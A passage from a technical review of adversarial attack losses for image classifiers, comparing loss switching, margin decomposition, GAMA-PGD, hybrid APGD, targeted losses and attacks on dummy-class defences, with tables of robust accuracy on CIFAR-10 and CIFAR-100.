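| *Average* | 55.80 | 56.08 | 56.87 | 57.09 | 56.95 | 58.47 |

(The published caption assigns the weights of the sum the other way round, which doesn't fit the numbers. On Zhang2020Geometry, for example, CE alone leaves 66.67% and the margin loss 60.40%. The column that the caption describes as mostly CE has 60.86%, close to the margin loss, and the other has 63.88%. The labels above therefore reverse the caption.)

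Alternation was the strongest on all 15 models, followed by the union and then the two sums. Averaged over the models, neither sum was much better than the margin loss alone. The sum's result also depends on a weight that the attacker must choose in advance. On Zhang2020Geometry, putting most of the weight on CE weakened the attack by three points.

Alternation beat the union by 0.11 to 0.46 points. Antoniou and colleagues attribute this to the second stage building on the first stage's progress, which the union discards. The results with the order reversed complicate this explanation. Switching from the margin loss to CE also keeps the earlier progress, but it was weaker than the union on all 15 models, by 0.01 to 0.60 points.

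These comparisons isolate the effect of where the second run starts, because the attack uses the same losses for the same number of fixed-size steps in each case. The margin loss does better starting from the end of a CE run than from the original image, whereas CE does worse starting from the end of a margin run, as in the three-class example.

The ranking applies to a small step budget. An evaluator who can run 100 steps per attack can run the full union, or add alternation to it so that the other attacks cover images for which the chosen order of losses is wrong.

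### Does switching widen the search?

To find out why alternation works, Antoniou and colleagues measured the $\ell_2$ distance between the images at successive steps of the attack, averaged over 100 images, for three CIFAR-10 classifiers. With a single loss, the distance shrinks during the run and then stays small, but with alternation it rises suddenly when the loss changes. They conclude that switching makes the search more diverse.

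Each step of the attack changes each pixel value by 2/255 unless the projection stops it, so the distance between successive images would be 0.43 if all 3,072 values moved by a full step. A distance of 0.2 means that only about a fifth of the values are moving, and most of the others are held at the limit. The sudden rise supports the narrower conclusion that the new loss reverses the direction for many of these values. But a value that moves back and forth adds as much to the plotted distance as one that keeps moving in the same direction. The distance between the images at the start and end of the second stage and the number of different runner-up classes along the way would be better measures of how far the search went.

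### The margin decomposition attack

Two earlier attacks also change their loss during a run, for reasons of their own. Ma and colleagues designed margin decomposition for imbalanced gradients, where one term of the margin loss drowns out the other. The attack optimises a single term first and then the whole margin loss:

$$L = \begin{cases} z_{\max} \text{ or } -z_y, \text{ alternating between restarts,} & \text{in the first } K' \text{ steps,} \\ z_{\max} - z_y & \text{in the remaining steps.} \end{cases}$$

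Ma and colleagues use 20 steps for the first stage and 80 for the second. Each stage has its own step-size schedule. In a stage of $n$ steps, the size after $j$ steps is

$$\alpha_j = \varepsilon\,\big(1 + \cos(\pi j/n)\big),$$

which starts at $2\varepsilon$, is down to $\varepsilon$ halfway through and approaches zero at the end. When the loss changes, the step size therefore jumps from almost zero back to $2\varepsilon$.

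Margin decomposition beat the best of four other untargeted attacks on each of 17 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, by between 0.54 and 6.41 points. The gain exceeded two points on six defences, including three that use label smoothing. On the adversarial interpolation defence, PGD was much weaker even with 400 steps and 100 restarts. It left 70.70% accuracy on a sample of 1,000 images, while margin decomposition left 45.07% on the full test set.

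The gain is much smaller once the attack targets each wrong class separately. Ma and colleagues replaced $z_{\max}$ with $z_t$ for a fixed target and compared this version with targeted Auto-PGD (APGD) on the DLR loss. The two were within 0.06 points on 13 of the 17 models, and the new version was stronger by 0.27 to 1.52 points on the other four. Targeting therefore handles many of the cases that the untargeted decomposition was designed for.

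Two further tests varied the stages themselves. Ma and colleagues dropped the second stage in one test and reversed the stages in another, both on adversarial interpolation. They report the share of all test images on which each version turned a right label into a wrong one. Subtracting these shares from the classifier's clean accuracy of 90.25% gives the robust accuracies:

| Version of the attack | Untargeted (%) | With fixed targets (%) |
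|---|---|---|
| One term, then the full margin | 45.07 | 37.54 |
| One term only | 45.72 | 37.69 |
| Full margin, then one term | 47.08 | 38.78 |

Dropping the second stage weakens the untargeted attack by only 0.65 points, while reversing the stages weakens it by 2.01. In a separate test, they kept the total at 100 steps and varied the first stage from 5 to 50 steps on four defences. The best length was 20 steps on three of them and 25 on the fourth. A larger initial step size in the first stage also helped, and they recommend starting at $2\varepsilon$ to $3\varepsilon$. They describe the first stage as a form of initialisation that uses gradients instead of random noise to choose where the main attack begins.

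### GAMA-PGD

The loss can also change gradually. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, add a temporary term to the margin between probabilities:

$$L = p_{\max}(x') - p_y(x') + \lambda \sum_i \big(p_i(x') - p_i(x)\big)^2.$$

The sum measures how far the attack has moved the classifier's probabilities from those of the original image $x$. Its weight $\lambda$ falls in equal steps to zero, after which only the margin remains. According to Antoniou and colleagues, $\lambda$ starts at 50 and reaches zero after a quarter of the run. The full attack, GAMA-PGD ("guided adversarial margin attack"), has these parts:

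1. Start by moving every pixel value by either $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at random.
2. Take a sign step along the gradient of $L$ and project back into the allowed set.
3. Reduce $\lambda$ and repeat, for 100 steps in all.
4. Divide the step size, initially $2\varepsilon$, by ten after 60 steps and again after 85.

(The published pseudocode compares the probabilities with those of the randomly altered starting image instead of the original. The extra term would then have no gradient in the first step.)

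Sriramanan and colleagues give two reasons why the term should help. One comes from graduated optimisation, a method that first solves a smoother version of a problem and then gradually restores the original. They illustrate it with the function

$$f(x) = 1 - x(x-2)(x+1)^2,$$

which has a low peak of height 1 at $x = -1$ and a high one of height 5.85 at $x = 1.37$. Gradient ascent from $x = -2$ stops at the low peak. Adding $\lambda(x+2)^2$ with $\lambda = 1$ rewards distance from the start and leaves only one peak, at $x = 1.70$. An attack that climbs this peak first and then reduces $\lambda$ to zero ends at 1.37.

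Their other reason concerns direction. The gradient of the extra term is

$$2\lambda \sum_i \big(p_i(x') - p_i(x)\big)\,\nabla p_i(x'),$$

so the classes whose probabilities have already changed most get the most weight. Take the cat picture, with original probabilities of 0.636 for cat, 0.234 for dog and 0.086 for frog. Suppose a few steps change these to 0.60, 0.24 and 0.12. Frog has gained 0.034 and dog only 0.006, so the extra term gives frog almost six times as much weight as dog, although dog is still the runner-up. The attack thus favours a class that responds strongly to changes in the image, much as MALT does when it ranks its targets.

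But the term reinforces any movement the attack has already made, whether or not it leads to an adversarial example. In the three-class example, moving in either direction takes the probabilities away from their original values, so if the attack has started to the right, the term pushes it further right.

On ten CIFAR-10 classifiers, one 100-step run of GAMA-PGD left robust accuracy 0.31 to 1.04 points lower than the best of PGD, two versions of APGD and untargeted FAB. It was also stronger than five restarts of FAB on all ten. MultiTargeted with five targets, which takes 500 steps, lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.39 points more than that single GAMA-PGD run, and was slightly weaker on two classifiers. A version of GAMA-PGD with five fixed targets was stronger than both on all ten.

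These results don't measure the effect of the extra term alone. In separate tests on one CIFAR-10 classifier, Sriramanan and colleagues found that three changes each made the 100-step attack stronger: measuring the margin in probabilities instead of logits, using the random $\pm\varepsilon$ start, and adding the decaying term.

### Is it the switch or the particular losses?

Antoniou and colleagues suggest that margin decomposition and GAMA-PGD both work because they change the loss during the run. GAMA-PGD changes it at each of the first 25 steps. To support this explanation, the researchers compared their three-loss attack with each of the two attacks on 15 CIFAR-10 models, using the step-size schedule of the attack being compared. With 100 steps, their attack was stronger than GAMA-PGD on 11 models, equally strong on two and weaker on two by at most 0.04 points. It was stronger than margin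 decomposition on 13 models. Most differences were below 0.3 points, but on Zhang2020Geometry GAMA-PGD was 1.10 points weaker.

They argue that CE, the margin loss and DLR each contain several logits, so all three should suffer from imbalanced gradients. If an attack that uses only such losses still beats margin decomposition, avoiding imbalance may not be what matters. However, the 15 models include none of the six on which margin decomposition gained more than two points, so the comparison leaves out the defences that Ma and colleagues' explanation is about. It also gives margin decomposition only one run per image, enough to try just one of the two terms, though a second comparison with five restarts gave a similar result. Antoniou and colleagues describe margin decomposition's first stage as half of the run, while Ma and colleagues found that a first stage of 20 steps was better.

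The result on adversarial interpolation is evidence against the switch as the main cause. The attack with only one term never changes loss during a run, yet it left 45.72% accuracy, compared with 73.05% for PGD. This doesn't prove the imbalance explanation, because much of PGD's weakness on this defence may come from its small fixed step of 0.8/255. MultiTargeted with the same step left 66.30%, while targeted APGD with DLR left 37.53%.

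Better evidence that the loss matters comes from SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the classifier's outputs. Ma and colleagues replaced its loss with the two-stage schedule and kept the number of queries the same. The success rate rose by 10.9 to 17.4 percentage points on three defences with strong imbalance. The losses can therefore make a large difference on these defences, but the experiment doesn't show whether the gain came from using a single term or from the switch.

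A few controlled experiments could settle more of this:

- An attack with the full margin loss in both stages, but with the step-size schedule of margin decomposition, would show how much comes from the jump in step size when the second stage begins.
- Starting with $z_{\max}$ alone and with $-z_y$ alone, on models with strong and weak imbalance, would test the explanation of Ma and colleagues. If they are right, the term with the smaller gradient should help, and mainly where the imbalance is strong. If any switch works, the two terms should help about equally everywhere.
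- For GAMA-PGD, an attack could hold $\lambda$ at 50 for 25 steps and then set it to zero. If this worked as well as the gradual reduction, smoothing would be a less convincing explanation.

Existing results rule out the simplest explanation, that any change of loss helps. Switching from the margin loss to DLR gains nothing, and reversing a useful order weakens the attack. For ordinary adversarially trained models, the distribution of weight among the wrong classes explains more. CE followed by the margin loss starts with many wrong classes and ends with one, and GAMA-PGD also starts with more than the runner-up. In tests by Xie and colleagues, MIFPE, which rescales the logits and never changes its loss, nearly matched alternation on almost every model. Margin decomposition doesn't fit this pattern, since $z_{\max}$ belongs to a single class from the start. Its large gains on heavily imbalanced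 models probably have a different cause.

### Hybrid APGD: one gradient of cross-entropy

If a long CE stage were necessary, an attack that used CE only briefly should gain little. Al-Najjar and Jelasity, in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, presented at the ESANN conference in 2026, tested such an attack. APGD computes a gradient at its starting point before its main loop begins. For classifiers with random components, this is an average over several passes, but an ordinary classifier needs only one. They changed the loss between this initial gradient and the main loop:

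- **Variant A** uses CE for the initial gradient and DLR for the main loop.
- **Variant B** uses DLR for the initial gradient and CE for the main loop.
- **Variant A+** is variant A with a few extra steps before the ordinary DLR steps, each directed away from a chosen class.

The results on a CIFAR-10 classifier with a WideResNet-28-10 network and 92.44% clean accuracy were:

| Attack | Robust accuracy (%) | Time (seconds) |
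|---|---|---|
| APGD, CE | 70.28 | 272 |
| APGD, DLR | 68.23 | 276 |
| Variant B | 69.55 | 274 |
| Variant A | 67.67 | 276 |
| Variant A+ | 67.44 | 275 |
| Targeted APGD | 67.29 | 1,938 |

Variant A+ comes within 0.15 points of targeted APGD in a seventh of the time. The gap was at most 0.18 points on 11 of the 12 models. The exception was a house-number classifier, where A+ left 64.72% accuracy and targeted APGD left 64.02%. On the four RobustBench models, A+ took 53% to 59% of the time of targeted APGD. The saving was smaller there because the untargeted attacks had five restarts.

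A single gradient can have so much influence because APGD's first step is large. In an $\ell_\infty$ ball, a sign step of $2\varepsilon$ takes every pixel value to its upper or lower limit, wherever it started. The signs of the CE gradient therefore determine the corner of the allowed set from which DLR continues. In the three-class example, one such step from $d = 0$ reaches $d = -1$ and succeeds.

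This undermines Antoniou and colleagues' assumption that each stage needs enough steps for its loss to stop improving. The results fit better with the idea, which both they and Ma and colleagues propose, that the first loss is a way to choose a starting point. However, no experiment has varied the number of CE steps from one to fifty on the same models with the same optimiser, so it is unclear how much a longer CE stage would add.

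Al-Najjar and Jelasity conclude that CE is the better loss for initialisation, because variant A always beat variant B. But A also uses DLR as its main loss, and DLR alone beat CE alone on all eight models where they tested B. Comparing each variant with APGD using the same main loss shows the effect of the initial gradient. On average over these eight models, starting with CE improved DLR by 0.64 points, and starting with DLR improved CE by 0.72. A run that replaced the initial gradient with random signs would show whether any different starting corner is enough to produce such gains.

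When APGD halves its step size, it returns to the point with the highest loss so far. CE is always positive, while DLR is at most zero as long as the image is classified correctly. If the program for variant A keeps the starting point's CE value as the best loss, then while the image is still classified correctly, no DLR value can exceed it and every halving returns the attack to the starting point. CE would then influence the attack more than once. The paper doesn't say how the program handles this.

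The extra steps of A+ change the target as the attack proceeds. At each step, the program picks the class with the tenth-highest logit for every image in a batch, and maximises the targeted DLR loss for that class with its sign reversed:

$$-\mathrm{DLR}_t = \frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})}.$$

The program also records the share of images whose tenth class is unchanged from the previous step. Once this share changes by more than its average change so far, the program switches to ordinary DLR. All later batches switch after the same number of steps.

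Al-Najjar and Jelasity describe these steps as moving away from class $t$, but the loss does more than that. The numerator seems to reward a higher true logit, which would defeat the purpose. While the true class ranks first, however, its logit is also in the denominator, and there it has the larger effect. For the cat picture with logits 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and with the last class as $t$, the gradient has these coefficients:

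| Class | Cat (true) | Dog | Frog | Deer | Truck ($t$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | −0.24 | 0 | +0.32 | +0.32 | −0.40 |

The steps lower the true logit and raise the third- and fourth-ranked classes, but give the runner-up no weight. Like CE, A+ therefore lets classes behind the runner-up move up early, before DLR concentrates on the leading rival. On the CIFAR-10 classifier in the table, A+ reduced accuracy by 0.23 points more than variant A did.

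Al-Najjar and Jelasity suggest replacing untargeted DLR with variant A or A+ in AutoAttack. This makes little difference in a union that already includes targeted APGD. On the same classifier, robust accuracy was 67.27% under targeted APGD with untargeted DLR and 67.25% under targeted APGD with A+, a difference of two images. Across all 12 models, A+ lowered the union's robust accuracy by at most 0.03 points, and on one CIFAR-100 model robust accuracy was 0.08 points higher with A+. The hybrid attack is more useful to an evaluator who doesn't have the compute for a targeted run.

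## When several conditions must hold at once

Cross-entropy (CE), the margin loss and the difference of logits ratio (DLR) can each be used to make a classifier output a wrong label. An attacker can run them separately, add them or switch between them, and the attack succeeds as long as the final label is wrong. Other attacks must meet several conditions with the same image. To force one particular label, for example, the attacker must make the target class score higher than every other class, not only the true one.

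### Any condition or every condition

Let $g_1, \dots, g_m$ be functions of the image, where $g_i(x') > 0$ means that condition $i$ holds. The attack succeeds if

$$\max_i g_i(x') > 0 \quad\text{(any condition is enough)}, \qquad \min_i g_i(x') > 0 \quad\text{(every condition must hold)}.$$

Suppose there are two conditions, each met when its value is positive, and two candidate images. Image A has the values 5 and −1, and image B has 0.5 and 0.5. Both images succeed if either condition is enough, but only B succeeds if both must hold. In that case, an attacker who maximises the sum of the values will choose A and fail, because A's large surplus on the first condition outweighs its deficit on the second, giving it a sum of 4 against B's 1.

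A union of attacks doesn't solve this problem. If one run meets the first condition and another run meets the second, the attacker has two failed images. The loss itself has to reflect that both conditions matter. One way is to maximise the smallest $g_i$. The Tchebycheff objective that Guo and colleagues applied to alternative losses does this with weights, and it suits joint conditions better. Another is to add up only the deficits and minimise the total:

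$$H(x') = \sum_i \max\big(0, -g_i(x')\big).$$

Image A has a total deficit of 1 and image B has none. Apart from exact ties, $H$ is zero only when every condition holds, because a surplus on one condition can't offset a deficit on another.

### Forcing one particular label

A strict targeted attack has to raise the target class's logit $z_t$ above every other logit, so each other class adds a condition. According to Tramèr and colleagues, papers that propose attacks tend to report this strict version, because an image that gets the chosen wrong label also counts as an untargeted success. Papers that propose defences tend to report untargeted attacks, because a classifier that resists untargeted attacks also resists targeted ones.

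The logit difference $z_t - z_y$ covers only one of the strict conditions. Three other losses take account of the remaining classes, and the attacker minimises all of them:

$$\mathrm{CE}_t = -\log p_t, \qquad M_t = \max\big(0,\; \max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t\big), \qquad \mathrm{MD}_t = \sum_{i\neq t}\max\big(0,\; z_i - z_t\big).$$

Targeted cross-entropy, $\mathrm{CE}_t$, is the usual choice. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019) combines it with projected gradient descent (PGD) and targets the class to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability. $M_t$ is the targeted margin of Carlini and Wagner. $\mathrm{MD}_t$ is the simplest form of the minimal-difference loss from *Constrained Gradient Descent* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2021). It acts on every logit that is still above the target's.

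All three losses raise the target's logit relative to the others, but they divide their weight differently. For the cat picture with logits 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog, frog, deer and truck, and with frog as the target, the weights are:

| Loss | Value | Cat (%) | Dog (%) | Deer (%) | Truck (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted CE | 2.45 | 70 | 26 | 3 | 1 |
| Targeted margin | 2 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
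| Minimal difference | 3 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Targeted CE puts a little of its weight on deer and truck, although frog already scores higher than both. With 999 rival classes, that share can be much larger. Like untargeted CE, it can also assign a lower loss to a failed attack than to a successful one. Suppose there are five classes. If the target has a probability of 0.48 and a single rival has the remaining 0.52, the attack has failed with a loss of 0.73. If the target has 0.24 and the four others have 0.19 each, the attack has succeeded, but the loss is 1.43.

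This mistake can't happen with the other two losses, because they reach zero only when no class is ahead of the target. But their gradients differ when several classes are ahead. Suppose dog and cat are both slightly ahead of frog, the target, and the attacker can change two numbers, $u$ and $v$. Frog's lead over cat grows by $u + 2v$ and its lead over dog by $u - 2v$. The targeted margin depends only on the class furthest ahead. If that is cat, the attack raises $v$, which puts dog in front, so the next step lowers $v$ again. The minimal-difference loss adds the two gradients, so the changes in $v$ cancel and the attack moves straight along $u$. With $\ell_2$ steps of length 0.1, two steps improve both leads by 0.2, compared with 0.09 for the targeted margin. With sign steps, the two losses tie in this example because each step changes $u$ by the full amount.

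According to *Constrained Gradient Descent*, the new loss differs from earlier ones mainly in using all the classes, whereas earlier losses commonly used only some of the logits. Lin and colleagues report that Auto-PGD finds more adversarial examples with the new loss. Their strongest results, however, come from a second attack, which also changes how the search handles the size of the perturbation.

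### A chosen label and a small change

In PGD, the projection keeps the perturbation small, so the loss only has to deal with the label. Carlini and Wagner instead put both aims into one objective and look for the smallest change that produces the target label:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert\delta\rVert + c\, f(x+\delta), \qquad f = M_t,$$

where the pixel values of $x + \delta$ must stay between 0 and 1. The constant $c$ sets the price of missing the target label. Some accounts attach the weight to the distance instead, including *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) and Tramèr and colleagues. Dividing the objective by that weight gives the form above.

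This is a weighted sum of two aims that must both be met, so it can go wrong in the same way as the sum for images A and B. Let the change be a single number $d$, let its cost be $d^2$, and suppose the target is behind by $3 - 2d$. The target draws level at $d = 1.5$. With $c = 1$, the objective is

$$d^2 + \max(0,\, 3 - 2d).$$

At $d = 1.5$ its value is 2.25, but at $d = 1$ it is only 2. The minimum is therefore at a point where the classifier doesn't give the target label, because the reduction in distance outweighs the failure to get that label.

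The remedy is to search for a suitable $c$:

1. Choose a starting value for $c$ and minimise the objective by gradient steps.
2. If the image doesn't get the target label, increase $c$.
3. If it does, save the image and try a smaller $c$, halfway down to the largest value that has failed.
4. Repeat this a fixed number of times and return the saved image with the smallest change.

In the example, every $c$ below 1.5 fails. Every $c$ from 1.5 upwards gives $d = 1.5$, the smallest change that reaches the boundary. A larger $c$ doesn't push $d$ past the boundary because $M_t$ is zero beyond it.

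Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses for $f$, some built from probabilities and some from logits, and the logit margin gave the best results. The one-number example suggests why the choice matters. If targeted CE replaces the margin, the penalty with two classes is $c\log(1 + e^{3-2d})$, which never reaches zero and keeps falling as $d$ grows, even after the label has changed. With $c = 10$ the minimum is at $d = 2.15$, 43% further than necessary. With $c = 2$ it is at $d = 1.25$, too small to change the label. Only $c = 3$ puts it at exactly $1.5$, the smallest change needed. A search can find that value of $c$, but it has to be much more precise than with the margin, and each image needs its own value. Probability losses also have the vanishing gradients that affect untargeted CE.

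An attack that finds the smallest change gives information about every perturbation limit at once. If it succeeds with a change of 1.5, the classifier isn't robust on that image for any limit of 1.5 or more. But each value of $c$ requires a full optimisation, whereas PGD needs only one run for a known limit.

Constrained Gradient Descent (CGD), the second attack of Lin and colleagues, includes a fixed limit on the size of the change in the optimisation, instead of relying on projection or clipping afterwards. Its loss extends the minimal-difference loss to cover both the label and the size of the change. Lin and colleagues report that CGD was more successful than the best earlier attacks by 0.9% to 4.2% on CIFAR-10 and by 8.6% to 13.6% on ImageNet, and took 11.4% to 18.8% less time. The larger gain on ImageNet would make sense if the extra classes in the loss matter, because ImageNet has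 far more classes that can compete with the target. But CGD changes both the loss and the treatment of the limit, so we can't tell from these figures how much each contributes.

### Defences with dummy classes

In the two cases so far, the attacker chose the extra conditions, but a defence can also impose them. In *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared classifiers trained with four standard methods and found that more than 80% of attacked CIFAR-10 images fooled either all four or none. They conclude that some attacked images are too hard to learn under their original label, and that forcing the network to learn them that way lowers its accuracy on clean images.

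Their defence, DUCAT ("dummy classes-based adversarial training"), gives every class a dummy partner. A network for $K$ classes then has $2K$ logits, and the partner of class $k$ is class $k + K$. In the published settings, the training label of a clean cat picture is 75% cat and 25% dummy cat, and the label of an attacked cat picture is 100% dummy cat. When the classifier is in use, a final step converts dummy labels back:

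$$\hat{y} = \begin{cases} k & \text{if } k \le K, \\ k - K & \text{if } k > K, \end{cases} \qquad k = \arg\max_{1 \le i \le 2K} z_i(x).$$

Both "cat" and "dummy cat" therefore count as cat. An attack on a cat picture succeeds only if some other class beats both of them:

$$\max_{i \notin \{y,\, y+K\}} z_i \;>\; \max(z_y,\, z_{y+K}).$$

There are still many alternatives on the left-hand side, since any other class will do. On the right-hand side there are two joint conditions.

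An ordinary attack on the $2K$ logits does not account for the second of these. Suppose the logits are 4 for cat, 3.5 for dummy cat and 3 for dog, with the rest far lower. The margin loss promotes the runner-up, dummy cat. After some attack steps, the logits might be 2 for cat, 4.2 for dummy cat and 3.4 for dog. The margin on the raw output is now +2.2, so the attack appears to have succeeded. But the classifier's final step maps dummy cat back to cat, and dog is still 0.8 behind. This failure is likely because the training labels teach the network to rank the dummy partner second on clean images.

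#### The loss in DAWA

DAWA, the "dummy-aware weighted attack" of March 2026, lowers both safe classes. Its loss is

$$L = \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(\tilde z,\, y) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(\tilde z,\, y+K), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c\,(z_y - z_{y+K})}},$$

where $\tilde z$ are the logits after the MIFPE rescaling, which divides them by the gap between the top two. The program treats $\alpha$ as a constant when it computes the gradient. The constant $c$ has nothing to do with the one in Carlini and Wagner's objective. It controls how sharply the weight moves from one safe class to the other. With $c = 2$, cat gets 73% of the weight at the start of the example and dummy cat 27%. Once the logits are 2 and 4.2, dummy cat gets almost 99%.

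Weighting the two cross-entropies equally could push the attack in the wrong direction. If the classifier gives cat a probability of 0.98 and dummy cat 0.01, the average of the two cross-entropies is 2.31, because the second is very large. If it gives each of them 0.3 and dog 0.4, the attack has succeeded but the average is only 1.20. An attacker who maximises the average would therefore prefer the first point, where the classifier still labels the picture a cat with a probability of 0.98.

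The adaptive weights avoid this, and the gradient shows how. Apart from a common factor, its coefficients are

$$p_y - \alpha \;\text{ for } z_y, \qquad p_{y+K} - (1-\alpha) \;\text{ for } z_{y+K}, \qquad p_i \;\text{ for every other class,}$$

with the probabilities taken after rescaling. If $\alpha$ equals the true class's share of the two safe probabilities, $p_y/(p_y + p_{y+K})$, this is exactly the gradient of $-\log(p_y + p_{y+K})$. That is ordinary cross-entropy for a classifier that treats cat and dummy cat as a single class. Both safe logits then fall together. At the start of the example, $c = 2$ gives exactly this value of $\alpha$ if the rescaling constant is 1.

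A very large $c$ turns the weighting into a switch. While cat leads, the loss is plain cross-entropy for cat, which pushes the image toward dummy cat. Once dummy cat leads, the loss can push the image back. In tests with $c$ between 0.1 and 100, the attack on one of the defended CIFAR-10 classifiers was strongest when $c$ was about 2 and weaker at 100.

The full attack takes 100 sign steps with momentum and a shrinking step size, and checks for success with the correct condition. A version with several targets takes 1,000 steps and raises the probabilities of a chosen wrong class and its dummy partner. Either one is enough here, because both classes lead to the same wrong label.

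#### Results

The table compares robust accuracies at 8/255, in per cent. The first column of results shows Wang and colleagues' AutoAttack measurements for the training method without dummy classes. The other columns are for the same method with dummy classes.

| Training method | AutoAttack, no dummy classes | AutoAttack | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, several targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, CIFAR-10 | 46.74 | 58.61 | 32.01 | 29.52 |
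| MART, CIFAR-10 | 46.70 | 50.18 | 40.65 | 39.83 |
| Consistency training, CIFAR-10 | 47.72 | 57.18 | 34.04 | 31.32 |
| PGD training, CIFAR-100 | 25.02 | 25.20 | 16.56 | 10.55 |
| MART, CIFAR-100 | 25.00 | 27.44 | 20.92 | 17.33 |
| Consistency training, CIFAR-100 | 25.39 | 25.66 | 19.16 | 14.21 |

Dummy classes seem to add almost 12 points of robustness to PGD training on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but the defence is 17 points less robust than PGD training alone when attacked by DAWA with several targets. It is less robust than its baseline in all six rows, by 7 to 17 points. The comparison slightly favours the baselines, which faced only AutoAttack, but a better attack usually lowers the measured robustness of ordinary adversarially trained classifiers by only a few tenths of a point. The dummy classes do improve accuracy on clean images, from 82.92% to 88.81% in the first row, so the defence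 appears to trade robustness for clean accuracy.

The other attacks' results fit this explanation. On the classifier in the first row, PGD with cross-entropy left 62.71% accuracy and the margin loss left 73.03%. The margin loss puts all its weight on the runner-up, which is usually the dummy partner, so the dummy should hinder this loss most. DAWA reduced accuracy below AutoAttack's figure after three steps.

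The first row of the table contains the headline result for DAWA, a drop from 58.61% to 29.52%. An overview chart published with the attack shows 56.80% for AutoAttack, 35.60% for DAWA and 26.42% for the version with several targets, which match no row in the table. These numbers may come from another trained copy of a classifier, since the 58.61% is an average over three training runs by Wang and colleagues. The total drop is about 30 points in both the table and the chart, but because their numbers differ, differences of two or three points between versions of DAWA deserve little weight.

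#### What AutoAttack was attacking

The AutoAttack figures in DAWA's comparison are identical to those in the paper by Wang and colleagues, so the comparison depends on how Wang and colleagues ran AutoAttack. They describe an attacker who sees all the logits but doesn't know which dummy class belongs to which real one. This implies that AutoAttack worked on the raw output with $2K$ classes, without the final conversion.

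The reported accuracy, however, must include the conversion. The network learns to label attacked images as dummies, so if "dummy cat" counted as an error, hardly any attacked image would be correct. Most likely, then, AutoAttack searched for any change in the raw label, and Wang and colleagues converted the labels of the resulting images before counting errors.

This would weaken AutoAttack for a reason unrelated to its losses. When the first attack turns cat into dummy cat, AutoAttack records a success and never runs the targeted attacks, FAB or Square Attack on that image. Once dummy cat is converted back to cat, the image counts as robust. AutoAttack's result on these classifiers is therefore no longer a union of four attacks on the real task.

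Wang and colleagues also tested larger perturbations. At 32/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.39% with PGD training and 6.74% when dummy classes were added. They take this difference as a sign that the network with dummy classes has learned to recognise attacked images in general. But an attack that stops at the dummy class gains little from a larger perturbation limit, so the evaluation could also explain the difference.

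#### The case for the original evaluation

Wang and colleagues anticipated the objection that an attacker might get around the dummy classes. They argue that a white-box attacker knows the architecture, weights, gradients and training data, but not the conversion, because it happens outside the network. The dummy classes can be in any order, so the attacker would have to query the system to work out the pairs.

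An attacker who has the model's parameters can easily discover this secret. The training label for every clean cat picture puts 25% of its weight on the dummy cat class, so the attacker can run a few clean pictures of each class through the network and see which dummy class usually comes second. Tramèr and colleagues also define white-box knowledge broadly enough to include any additional information the attack needs. A defence that depends on hiding a list of ten pairs may still hinder an attacker who sees only final labels, but that is a weaker claim than robustness to white-box attacks.

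Their other argument is an experiment in which they ran ten-step PGD with a random target class for each image, to steer the attack away from the matching dummy. Accuracy was 70.23% when the targets were real classes and 70.77% when they were dummies, compared with 65.10% under the untargeted attack. They conclude that targeted attacks are no more dangerous to the defence than untargeted ones.

One random target is a weak test, though. The baseline, PGD training without dummy classes, kept 73.02% accuracy under this attack but only 46.74% under AutoAttack. An attack often can't move an image into a single randomly chosen class, which is why MultiTargeted tries them all. Against random real targets, the classifier with dummy classes also did worse than the one without, which is a reason for caution about the defence.

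To separate the two possible causes of the gap, an evaluator could replace each pair of logits with its maximum, $\max(z_k, z_{k+K})$, and run AutoAttack on the resulting $K$ logits. The final labels would stay the same. If the classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack then came close to its accuracy under DAWA, the error in the original success condition would explain almost all of the gap. If DAWA remained clearly stronger, its weighting would explain part of it.

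### Matching the loss to the success condition

The dummy-class result is an example of a more general problem. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. Even a perfect optimiser can fail with an inconsistent loss, as happens with cross-entropy in Robey and colleagues' ten-class example. Tramèr and colleagues list this problem for five of the 13 defences they broke. It is different from the more familiar problem of gradients that are hard to follow, and more steps or restarts can't fix it.

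A consistent loss must also have useful gradients, which the 0-1 loss lacks. So Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with the simplest loss that describes the whole defence, and adding terms only if that loss fails.

A mismatched loss can still work, as one attack on a voting defence shows. The defence takes a vote among three models, so an attacker has to fool at least two. The attack followed an average over the three models, which doesn't require two to be fooled. If the attacker's margins are +5, −1 and −1, the average is +1, although two models still vote for the true class. Even so, the attack cut the defence's accuracy to 1.5%.

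The average probably worked because the three conditions didn't conflict. Models trained for the same task often share weaknesses, so a change that fools one tends to bring the others closer to an error. Dummy classes make the conditions conflict. Training assigns attacked images the dummy label, so the easiest way to lower the true class's logit is to raise its dummy partner's. An attack that ignores the second condition therefore moves away from meeting it.

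## What the measured robustness means

A robust accuracy of 67% depends on the attack and the test images as well as the classifier. Two evaluators can get different figures for the same classifier if one uses more gradient steps, fewer images or a different combination of losses. Comparing such figures requires knowing how much computation each attack used and how many images it ran on.

### Comparing attacks at equal cost

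The usual unit of cost for a white-box attack is one gradient evaluation, a forward and a backward pass for one image. For an attack with several parts, the cost per image is

$$C = \sum_{l} T_l \, R_l \, n_l,$$

where part $l$ has $T_l$ targets (one if it is untargeted), $R_l$ restarts and $n_l$ steps per run. With equal step counts, eight separate attacks therefore cost eight times as much as one attack on the sum of their losses.

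Xie and colleagues ran 17 attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier (WideResNet-28-10, 92.44% clean accuracy). Each untargeted attack ran for 100 steps, and each targeted attack ran for 100 steps per target, with nine targets. The step counts below are calculated from these settings. PMA is their probability margin attack.

| Attack | Gradient steps per image | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 100 | 70.31 |
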